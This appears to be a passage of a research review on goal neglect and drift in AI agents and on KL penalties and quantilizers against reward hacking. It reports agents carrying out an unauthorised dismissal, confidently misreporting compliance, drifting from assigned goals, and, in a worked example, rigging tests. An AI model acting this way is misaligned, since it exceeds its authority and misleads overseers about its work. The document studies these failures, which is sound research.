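Agents used for work usually have to follow many rules at once. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) contains 65 office tasks, each with its own company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests are short, such as handling the day's emails according to the handbook. Programs check the results against 824 criteria, 28% of which detect forbidden actions, and an agent passes only if it meets every criterion for the task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best result of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2% of attempts. Many failures were narrow. When the researchers allowed one missed criterion per attempt, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

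An agent can fail these tasks through misreading or poor planning, so the pass rates don't measure neglect either. The transcripts are more informative about neglect. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who isn't one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for written authorisation from the two named people, found none and dismissed the employee anyway.

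That attempt seems to meet all the conditions for neglect. The search shows that the agent understood the rule, and it could have followed the rule by waiting. Unlike the CheatBench agent that opened a colleague's protein designs, it had no checker to satisfy. But a senior manager had given it an order, and it may have decided that the order mattered more than the rule.

Other failures look like neglect but come from factual errors. In a finance task, any item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's profile, wrongly concluded that the analyst was the company's Finance Controller, and cleared the item. It tried to apply the rule but got the analyst's role wrong. A medical task is harder to classify. The handbook prohibited insurance requests based on laboratory results more than six months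 old, and the results on file were one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the results file, although the file's name included the date. This was neglect if the model had read and understood the handbook's rule.

Gemini then reported that it had followed the procedure "strictly". Nearly every failed attempt ended with a similarly confident report, often citing the sections that the agent had broken. This suggests that the agents could still state the rules, but supervisors can't rely on the citations as evidence of compliance.

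Agents may have the ability to avoid many of the errors they make. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent writes down specific suspicions about an action and tests them before taking it. On the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, agents using this procedure completed 84.7% of tasks, 14.9 percentage points more than with the best alternative. The suspicions helped substantially only if the agent settled on them before it started testing. However, the procedure also makes agents gather new evidence, so some of the errors it prevented may have come from a lack of information.

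### Adding a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether extra work makes models drop an instruction. The experiment started with 90 prompts, each combining a request with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal then added a second task, such as answering a trivia question, solving maths problems or summarising an article. A program checked whether the answers followed the formatting rule. The full experiment covered three models and more than 8,000 prompts.

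| Model | No second task | One maths problem | Three maths problems | Five maths problems | Five maths problems, reminder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 84% | 71% | 67% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 79% | 84% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 82% | 84% | 70% | 98% |

Without a second task, the models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time. Adding a second task lowered this by about 1 to 20 percentage points in the main results, though Mittal summarises the drop as 2% to 21%. Mittal did not ask the models to state the rule afterwards, but they probably could have, since it was still in the prompt.

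Compliance fell much more for some instructions than for others. When one maths problem was added, DeepSeek's compliance with instructions to end on a set phrase fell by 50 points, while its compliance with bans on particular words barely fell. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the figures for each are rough. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every word, while a closing phrase is required only after hundreds of words of other work.

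Part of the 50-point drop may come from models misunderstanding the prompts, which would not be neglect. The prompts asked for a piece of writing that ended with a set phrase, and then for an additional task, such as a maths problem. A model might end the piece with the phrase and then solve the problem, which is a reasonable reading of the request but fails the check.

The reminder version put the formatting rule under a prominent heading and ended with a sentence telling the model to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version also left out the original writing task, so the models had less to do and there was less ambiguity about which part of the answer the rule covered. In a separate experiment with up to five rules at once, Mittal compared prompts with and without the closing reminder. The reminder raised compliance by only 2 to 6 points on average, and in some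 settings lowered it. The closing reminder may therefore account for only part of the recovery in the table.

That experiment also suggests rules can interfere with one another. With three maths problems to solve, o4-mini followed a single formatting rule 97% of the time. If it had followed each of five rules independently at that rate, it would have followed all five in 86% of answers, but it did so in only 33%. This resembles Duncan and colleagues' finding that people show more goal neglect when they have learned more rules. DeepSeek, however, followed all five rules more often than its single-rule result would predict. Mittal used only ten prompts for each setting, so both results are tentative.

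### Separating effort from ability

An agent that does badly on a large task may have lacked the ability to do better. To account for this, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested each model's abilities on smaller tasks. In one experiment, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error of about 10%, and the researchers told the model that repeated measurements would improve its estimate.

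They first recorded the model's errors when its only job was to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The simulation shows how high a tower the model could build if it measured as carefully as it does when measuring is the whole task. The model's goal-directedness is

GD = (actual − random) / (achievable − random),

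where the three quantities are the average heights of the model's own towers, of towers made from randomly chosen blocks, and of the simulated towers. Suppose random choice gives 15 cm, the simulation gives 17 cm and the model's own towers average 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement of which it is capable. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does its best.

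Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. The larger task's longer text did not explain the difference. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. When the researchers encouraged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of what it could achieve.

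The scores are out of date, since Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025. Even then, the best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full goal-directedness. The method is still valuable because it checks ability more thoroughly than the experiments on formatting or company rules. It is weaker on another condition, because the models were not required to measure each block several times. Doing so was only a good way to reach the goal, so the clearest sign of neglect is a transcript like Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The models may also have been saving effort. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

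### Drifting from an assigned goal

In the experiments described so far, a model fails during a single task or answer. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for gradual failure by having models manage a simulated investment fund over many trading quarters. The prompt set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund, while emails and news articles pressed the agent to pursue profit. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to reducing emissions and sell its polluting shares. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1, both for what the agent bought and for what it failed to sell.

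Agents drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. After the profit phase, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right shares, but it kept more of the wrong ones when that phase had lasted longer. An agent that repairs the code but skips the changelog makes a similar mistake.

However, the agents also misreported their goal, so much of this drift was not neglect. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, stated a goal different from the assigned one in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which barely drifted, never did.

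Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under pressure alone, these models barely drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had them continue from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps, with its messages and trades presented as their own. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

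The strongest evidence of neglect comes from the version with a temporary goal, in which the agent had to reduce emissions for a time and then return to profit. After taking over a long history from GPT-4o mini, most models identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly. But they kept the environmental shares they had inherited, even though the prompt told them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. They had recovered fully in other settings, so they probably could have here too.

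It is less certain that all the models understood the instruction about existing holdings. In a related test, GPT-5-mini drifted when Menon and colleagues removed this instruction from the prompt and stopped drifting when they restored it. Ambiguity evidently caused that model's failure, and some ambiguity may have remained for the other models. The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to put the sickest first, most models recovered after taking over from a drifting agent.

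### Reminders during long tasks

Arike and colleagues made the goal clearer by reminding the agent in the prompt of its "one and only goal" and telling it to ignore the competing one. This significantly reduced drift under outside pressure in every model, but it did not prevent drift after the agent had pursued a temporary goal for a long time.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested reminders given partway through a conversation. Three older open models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with an assigned goal. The researchers measured drift as the KL divergence of the model's word probabilities from those of GPT-4.1. The divergence settled at a roughly constant level instead of growing. Restating the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. It also raised another language model's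 ratings of how well the answers fitted the goal by 0.2 to 0.6 points out of 5. These ratings are better evidence than the divergence, because a model can choose different words from GPT-4.1 and still pursue its goal. In some cases, the drift resumed after the reminder.

A reminder can also come from a system that watches the agent. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to follow an agent's work and intervene when the agent strayed. Across seven question-answering benchmarks, this raised the agent's score by 6.66 points with about one intervention per task. Without that training, the second model raised the score by only 1.84 points. The interventions could include advice as well as reminders, so the gain does not show how many of the failures were neglect.

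### Possible causes

Atomic chess gives the best evidence that trained habits compete with stated rules. Co and Konuganti tested models on the same positions under ordinary and atomic rules, choosing positions where the habitual move would be wrong in atomic chess. Letting the models reason for longer narrowed the performance gap between the two games but did not close it. Habit may not explain the whole gap, because applying an unfamiliar rule is also harder than playing ordinary chess. It is a more convincing explanation for the cases where the model had already worked out the consequences of the move.

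The evidence that load causes neglect is weaker. Mittal varied the amount of work directly, but two of the three models followed the formatting rule more often with three maths problems than with one. In the block experiments, models measured less carefully whenever measuring was part of a larger task, but the choice of larger task made little difference. Both results suggest that having something else to do contributes to neglect, but neither shows that neglect rises steadily with the amount of work.

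Researchers often suspect that distance from the instruction causes goal neglect in long tasks. Panavas and colleagues suggest that a handbook's influence fades as the agent takes more steps, but they did not vary the distance. Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance alone by replacing the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower with the filler for almost every model, so distance alone explains little of it.

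The content of the intervening text seems to matter more. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested kept to their goal after 30 steps of their own work, but several drifted from it after 30 steps of work by GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that models imitate what they appear to have done before. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing an agent's past messages with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replaced messages. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to have drifted more originally, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant.

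Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents drift because they give the system prompt too little priority over later messages. They sent the agents a user message that directly contradicted the assigned goal. Qwen3-235B, which drifted readily in other settings, was among the better models at keeping to the assigned goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always obeyed the user, even though it resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. Giving the system prompt too little priority is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of drift.

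Shen and colleagues attribute drift to temporary subgoals that displace the main one. In their example, an agent has to identify an actress and then answer a question about her. Its first search identifies her, but it runs three more searches on the same film. In the fund experiment, longer temporary phases led to more drift, which fits this account. Imitation would explain that result equally well, because an agent that has pursued profit for longer has also left more examples of profit-seeking to copy, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

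Research on models' internals may help explain how a model can state a goal without acting on it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a coding model lists of two to four small programming jobs. They found a set of *attention heads*, components that bring information from earlier text to the current position, whose output indicated which job the model would do next. They then changed what these heads read from the list and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model switched to the substituted job about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the instructions rather than carrying it forward from word to word.

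If that is right, neglect could occur when a model fails to re-read a requirement at the point where it applies. The model could still state the requirement when asked, because the question would make it re-read it. This is a conjecture, because Sen Sharma and colleagues studied models that were carrying out their tasks. It also fits atomic chess poorly, since the model has just written out why the move is bad. Researchers could test it by checking whether these heads encode the changelog requirement when a coding agent is about to submit its work without an entry.

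No experiment described here tests whether models neglect requirements that training never rewarded. To test this, one could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one would be rewarded for meeting a particular requirement, such as writing changelog entries. The handbook tasks would suit this experiment because Panavas and colleagues designed them for training as well as testing and wrote a separate check for each requirement. If the copy trained without that reward could state the requirement equally well but met it less often, the missing reward would be the cause.

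## Objectives that charge for departing from default behaviour

In standard decision theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected reward, however much work it takes to find. *Bounded rationality*, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s, concerns agents with limited time, memory and energy. For example, Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, note that a predator would catch an antelope that tried to compare every escape route. They suggest that a bounded agent maximises expected reward minus a penalty for processing information. They measure this penalty by how far the agent's choices depart from its choices before deliberation.

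### The objective and its solution

Suppose that an agent has to choose one action a. The reference policy π₀ gives the probability of each action before the agent deliberates, and the policy π gives the probability afterwards. The free-energy objective is

F(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL divergence of π from π₀. The weight β is the price of one nat of divergence, in units of reward. (Ortega and Braun use the inverse of this weight, so their β is high when departures are cheap.)

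The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Since r(a) = β ln exp(r(a)/β), the two sums combine into one: F(π) = −β Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / (π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))].
2. The numbers π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) generally don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper policy: π\*(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.
3. Replacing π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) with Zπ\*(a) in step 1 gives F(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The agent's choice of policy doesn't affect β ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π = π\*.

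Each action thus starts with its probability under the reference policy, which is then multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For any two actions a and b,

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

If two actions earn the same reward, their relative odds are the same under the optimal policy as under the reference policy. Suppose no test covers the changelog, and a coding agent's reference policy adds an entry after 40% of its repairs. The optimal policy will also add one after 40% of them, whatever the value of β. The penalty therefore preserves habits that don't affect the reward, whether good or neglectful.

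When β is very large, exp(r(a)/β) is close to 1 for every action, so the agent stays close to its reference policy, π₀. As β approaches 0, the probability of the action with the highest reward approaches 1, provided that the action has nonzero probability under π₀. An action with zero probability under π₀ has zero probability at every β.

### Why it is a "free energy"

In physics, the Helmholtz free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work at a constant temperature. It is F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy, a measure of disorder. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) illustrates this with molecules in a box. Molecules that all move to the left can drive a turbine, but the same energy in random motion can't all become work.

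The agent's objective has the same form. If the reference policy chooses among N actions with equal probability, the KL divergence is ln N − H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) is the entropy of the agent's policy. The objective is then

expected reward + βH(π) − β ln N.

Reward corresponds to negative energy and β to temperature, so maximising this objective is the same as minimising a free energy. The resemblance is only mathematical. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses the term "free energy" for different quantities.

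### A coding agent with three options

Suppose that a coding agent can fix a bug, rig the tests or hand in a partial fix:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward | Probability under π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.9 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rig the tests | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hand in a partial fix | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.65 |

The honest fix earns slightly less than the maximum, for example because one test is faulty. The expected true reward under the reference policy is 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.65 × 0.1 ≈ 0.37.

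At β = 0.2, the agent divides each proxy reward by 0.2, takes the exponential and multiplies by the reference probability:

- Fix: 0.30 × e^4.5 = 27.01
- Rig: 0.05 × e^5 = 7.42
- Partial fix: 0.65 × e^1 = 1.77

The total is 36.19, so the probabilities are 0.746, 0.205 and 0.049. The expected true reward is 0.746 + 0.1 × 0.049 ≈ 0.75.

At β = 0.05, the same calculation gives:

- Fix: 0.30 × e^18 ≈ 19.70 million
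- Rig: 0.05 × e^20 ≈ 24.26 million
- Partial fix: 0.65 × e^4 ≈ 35

The agent now fixes the bug with probability 0.448 and rigs the tests with probability 0.552, for an expected true reward of about 0.45. The full results are:

| β | Fix | Rig | Partial fix | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
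| 1 | 44% | 8% | 48% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 75% | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 31% | 0.1% | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.51 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 2.76 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

As β falls and the penalty weakens, the true reward rises and then falls, as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. At first the agent mostly shifts away from partial fixes, which earn far less than either rigging or an honest fix. Rigging earns only 0.1 more than an honest fix, so the difference between them matters only when β is small. The odds of fixing against rigging are 6 × exp(−0.1/β), because the reference policy is six times as likely to fix honestly as to rig. Rigging becomes more likely than fixing when β falls below about 0.056.

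The true reward peaks at a β of about 0.18, but the proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who saw only the proxy reward would not know where to stop lowering β. Even at the peak, the agent rigs the tests more than a fifth of the time, compared with 5% under the reference policy. The penalty makes rigging rarer than under unrestrained optimisation, but not rarer than it was before training. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the agent isn't reward hacking until β falls below about 0.043, where its true reward drops below that of the reference policy.

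The benefit also depends on the reference policy. If that policy rigged the tests 30% of the time and fixed the bug 5% of the time, the expected true reward would start at 0.115 and would not exceed 0.12 at any β.

### Does KL divergence measure resources?

Ortega and Braun give a physical argument for why a difference between two policies could represent time or energy. It starts with a single molecule in a box at temperature T. Confining the molecule to a fraction p of the box takes kT ln(1/p) of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and fixes log₂(1/p) bits of information about its position. Fixing information therefore takes energy, and the amount per bit depends on the device. Setting a door or a train to a chosen position takes more energy per bit than confining a molecule.

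They also derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of options: the cost depends only on the probability of the target, the costs of successive stages add up, and a less probable target costs more. Only a logarithm satisfies all three. For example, going from 64 equally likely options to 8 and then to 1 costs ln 8 + ln 8 = ln 64, the same as going from 64 to 1 directly.

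*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) relates this penalty to search. An agent can reach the optimal policy by drawing actions at random from its reference policy and accepting each with probability exp((r(a) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the coding example, the agent needs an average of 1.6 draws at β = 1, about 4 at β = 0.2 and about 19 at β = 0.02. Lowering β lengthens the search and, in this example, makes it more likely to end with rigged tests.

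The theory penalises a search for a target in proportion to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A search that takes a million draws receives only twice the penalty of one that takes a thousand, although it uses a thousand times as much computation.

An agent can also use a lot of computation without departing from its default behaviour. It might think for an hour and then take its usual action, or run an hour of tests because it always does, and neither would increase the KL divergence. Conversely, a large departure can take little computation. In the coding example, always rigging the tests has a divergence of 3.0 nats, compared with 1.2 for always fixing the bug and 0.4 for always handing in a partial fix, yet rigging the tests might mean changing a single line.

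The same departure can also take very different amounts of work. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) compares two ways of finding an item in a list. In a sorted list of 1,024 items, checking them one by one takes about 500 steps on average, while repeatedly halving the list takes about 10. Both methods narrow 1,024 equally likely options to one, a divergence of 10 bits. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL divergence may describe the minimum work required by any strategy. This claim is more plausible, but knowing the minimum doesn't tell us how much work an agent actually did.

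Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, use KL divergence as a proxy for any resource. They argue briefly for this broader claim, on the grounds that every resource must increase with the amount of information processed. They are more cautious in their 2020 paper, noting that a measure of this kind depends only on where deliberation starts and ends, so it can stand in for a single resource, such as time, but can't show how to trade time against memory or power.

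KL divergence also ignores how similar actions are. Evans, Ardon and Ganesh (2025), in *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints*, examined a game in which people repeatedly chose how many of their 40 tokens to give to a common pool. Most changed their contribution by fewer than 5 tokens from round to round. A KL penalty doesn't treat a change from 20 tokens to 21 as smaller than one from 20 to 40, and it becomes infinite if the reference policy gives the new choice zero probability. Evans and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability has to move between actions.

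A KL penalty is better understood as a control cost than as an effort cost, because it penalises an agent for departing from its default behaviour whether or not doing so takes effort.

### The same formula in language-model training

The KL penalty in RLHF doesn't depend on the claim about resources. An action is a complete answer to a prompt, r is the reward model's score, and π₀ is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from π₀, which is the free-energy objective for each prompt.

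The penalty came from *KL control*, a method in control theory that penalises a controller for changing how a system would behave by itself. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) traces its use in this field to Jaques and colleagues, who added it to the reward to discourage large deviations from the original model. Its usual purpose is to preserve what the model can already do. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, describe a balance between finding new solutions and keeping the model's basic capabilities. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which presents a language model for research on catalysts, uses the penalty to prevent worse language, drifting formats and "exploitative outputs", and only the last of these concerns reward hacking. The penalty isn't specific to reinforcement learning. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes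 Alignment* (2026) describes a version for training on example answers.

Developers can't calculate π\* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. They estimate the divergence from the answers that the model produces. For an answer y with T tokens, they compare the two models' probabilities at each token and add up the differences:

Σₜ [ln π(yₜ | earlier text) − ln π₀(yₜ | earlier text)].

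The average of this sum over the model's answers is the KL divergence. *CatalyticMLLM* divides the sum by T, which lowers the penalty for the same total departure in a longer answer, so its objective is not exactly the free-energy objective.

The formula also describes where training would end if it fully succeeded. Actual training moves towards π\* in small steps, and the proof by Shang and colleagues suggests that it may stall well short.

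### Limited agents and charged agents

An agent may stay close to its reference policy because it can't depart further, or because it has to pay for departing. Gottwald and Braun's 2018 paper starts with a *limited* agent, which maximises its expected reward subject to a maximum KL divergence D:

maximise Σ π(a) r(a), subject to KL(π‖π₀) ≤ D.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this limit into a penalty by finding the β at which the agent just reaches D. In the coding example, an agent limited to 0.84 nats behaves exactly like an agent with a penalty of β = 0.2.

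A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed charge, but it can't make an agent exceed a limit. Suppose the developer multiplies every proxy reward by 10 and changes nothing else. The limited agent behaves as before, because it still can't go beyond 0.84 nats, and its expected true reward on the original scale remains 0.75. For the charged agent, the change has the same effect as reducing β from 0.2 to 0.02, so the agent rigs the tests 96% of the time and its expected true reward falls to 0.04.

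A similar distinction applies to computation. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent *bounded optimal* if it runs the best program possible on its hardware. They contrast this with *metalevel rationality*, in which an agent works out which computations are worth performing. Working this out also takes computation, and Ortega, Braun and colleagues note that an agent that tried to account for that computation too would face an infinite regress. They avoid the problem by modelling an agent that tries to maximise its reward until something interrupts it at a moment it can't predict. To an observer, the agent seems to be balancing reward against computation, although it never considers how much computation it uses.

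A time limit and a penalty for each minute used affect goal neglect differently. If a coding agent has ten minutes and finishes its repair in six, the limit gives it no reason to skip the changelog entry, but a per-minute penalty does. If the limit leaves no time for the entry, leaving it out counts as inability rather than neglect.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* restricts optimisation without imposing a charge or a limit on resources. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. A quantilizer ranks the actions that the reference policy might take by their proxy reward and samples at random from the best fraction q. At q = 0.1, for example, it samples from the top 10% of the reference policy's probability. Applied to the coding agent, this gives:

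| q | Fix | Rig | Partial fix | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.63 |
| 0.35 | 86% | 14% | 0% | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The best quantilizer achieves 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the best KL penalty. At q = 0.35, both rigging and fixing fall within the top fraction, so the quantilizer does not favour rigging for its slightly higher proxy reward. A *satisficer* (Simon's name for an agent that accepts the first option above some threshold) would do equally well here if it drew actions from the reference policy and accepted any with a proxy reward above 0.8.

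The main attraction of quantilizers is the guarantee that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI explains that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore at most 10 times that of relying on the reference policy, and at most 100 times with q = 0.01. Among strategies that keep the expected cost within these bounds, quantilizers achieve the highest expected proxy reward.

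A KL penalty can allow a much larger increase in the probability of a disastrous action than a quantilizer does. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million attempts, and this action has a proxy reward of 1 while every other action has 0. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the KL penalty takes the disastrous action 99.8% of the time. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer takes it at most once in 100,000 attempts.

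This guarantee covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but has an upper limit, quantilizing gives the best worst-case result. If it has a lower limit but no upper limit, either copying the demonstrations or maximising the proxy gives a better guarantee.

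Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations that scored highest on a proxy reward. In all three tasks, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy. Only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly outperformed simple imitation, and only in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, one of which, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones and learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

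The intuition behind quantilizers and satisficers, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that finding a reward hack takes more optimisation pressure than finding the desired behaviour. That may not hold for a coding agent that can read its tests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy reference policy would come from and how a designer would choose q. As the designer lowers q, performance seems to improve and the risk grows until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the coding example, lowering q from 0.35 to 0.05 raises the expected proxy reward from 0.91 to 1 but reduces the true reward from 0.86 to 0.

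MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The bound also weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes each step of a task separately. With q = 0.1, each step can become 10 times as likely, so a sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely. Coding agents often take dozens of steps, so the guarantee is much more useful if the agent samples a complete plan once.

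## Whether a KL penalty prevents reward hacking

In the coding-agent example, a well-chosen KL penalty doubled the true reward, but with a penalty one-tenth as strong, the agent still rigged the tests 96% of the time. Some researchers have proved that staying near the reference policy guarantees a good result under certain conditions, while others have found conditions under which the penalty doesn't help or makes the agent less accurate.

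### The first steps away from the reference policy

Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent optimises it gently, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts from a reference policy that picks at random among the best policies open to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. It then maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the reference policy,

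where λ is the optimisation pressure and equals 1/β. However few bits about the true reward the proxy may carry, some proxy within that limit and some λ above 0 give a better result than the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that the policies in the starting mix sometimes differ in true reward.

In the proof, λ rises slightly from 0. Each policy's probability then changes in proportion to the gap between its proxy reward and the average, so the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the reference policy. Marklund and colleagues' proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number η, plus independent noise. On average, its covariance with the true reward is η times the variance of the true reward. Shrinking η can remove almost all the proxy's information about the true reward, but the covariance stays positive, so the true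 reward rises at first. In the coding-agent example, the covariance is 0.12, close to the agent's actual gain of 0.13 at λ = 1.

The theorem shows that a good level of pressure exists, but it doesn't help a developer find that level, because the slope at zero doesn't indicate where the true reward will peak. The chosen proxy is also unusually benign, because its errors are unrelated to the true reward.

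### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for any proxy that correlates with the true reward under the reference policy. It uses the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, another measure of how far two distributions are apart:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref.

The sum covers every pair of a state and an action, and μ is the share of time that a policy spends on each pair, with later steps counting for less. The proof takes four steps:

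1. Rescale both rewards by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results P for the proxy and T for the true reward. Under the reference policy, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r.
2. Split the proxy into a part that the true reward explains and a remainder: P = rT + E. Under the reference policy, E has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².
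3. Under a new policy π, the average of E is Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)E, because its average under the reference policy is 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. Rearrange step 2 as T = (P − E)/r and take averages under π.

The result, with gains measured in standard deviations, is

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The square root is the most that the proxy's errors could add to the score after a shift of that size. Any gain beyond it must be real. In the coding-agent example, r is 0.84, and the guarantee turns out to be fairly close to the truth (the gains below are in the original units):

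| β | χ² divergence | Gain in proxy reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 5.76 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.02 | 17.5 | 0.55 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest maximising the proxy reward minus σ_proxy√(1 − r²) × √χ². The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of 0, so a policy that maximises this objective can't do worse than the reference policy on the true reward, which means it can't be reward hacking by their definition.

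The guarantee may still be of little use. For any correlation r between 0 and 1, the researchers construct an environment in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards but no policy has a guaranteed gain above 0. A weak correlation also lowers the most the bound can guarantee. At χ² = 1, the bound can't exceed 0.63 standard deviations for r = 0.9, or 0.15 for r = 0.3. It also doesn't apply to a policy that does anything the reference policy never does, so it doesn't cover new solutions.

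A developer would also have to estimate r, which is possible in principle because people need to check only a sample of the reference policy's work. But if the reference policy uses an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of a few hundred would probably contain no example of it. The estimate of r would then be slightly too high, and the penalty would be too weak against this kind of exploit, which optimisation might find.

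### KL or χ², actions or visited states

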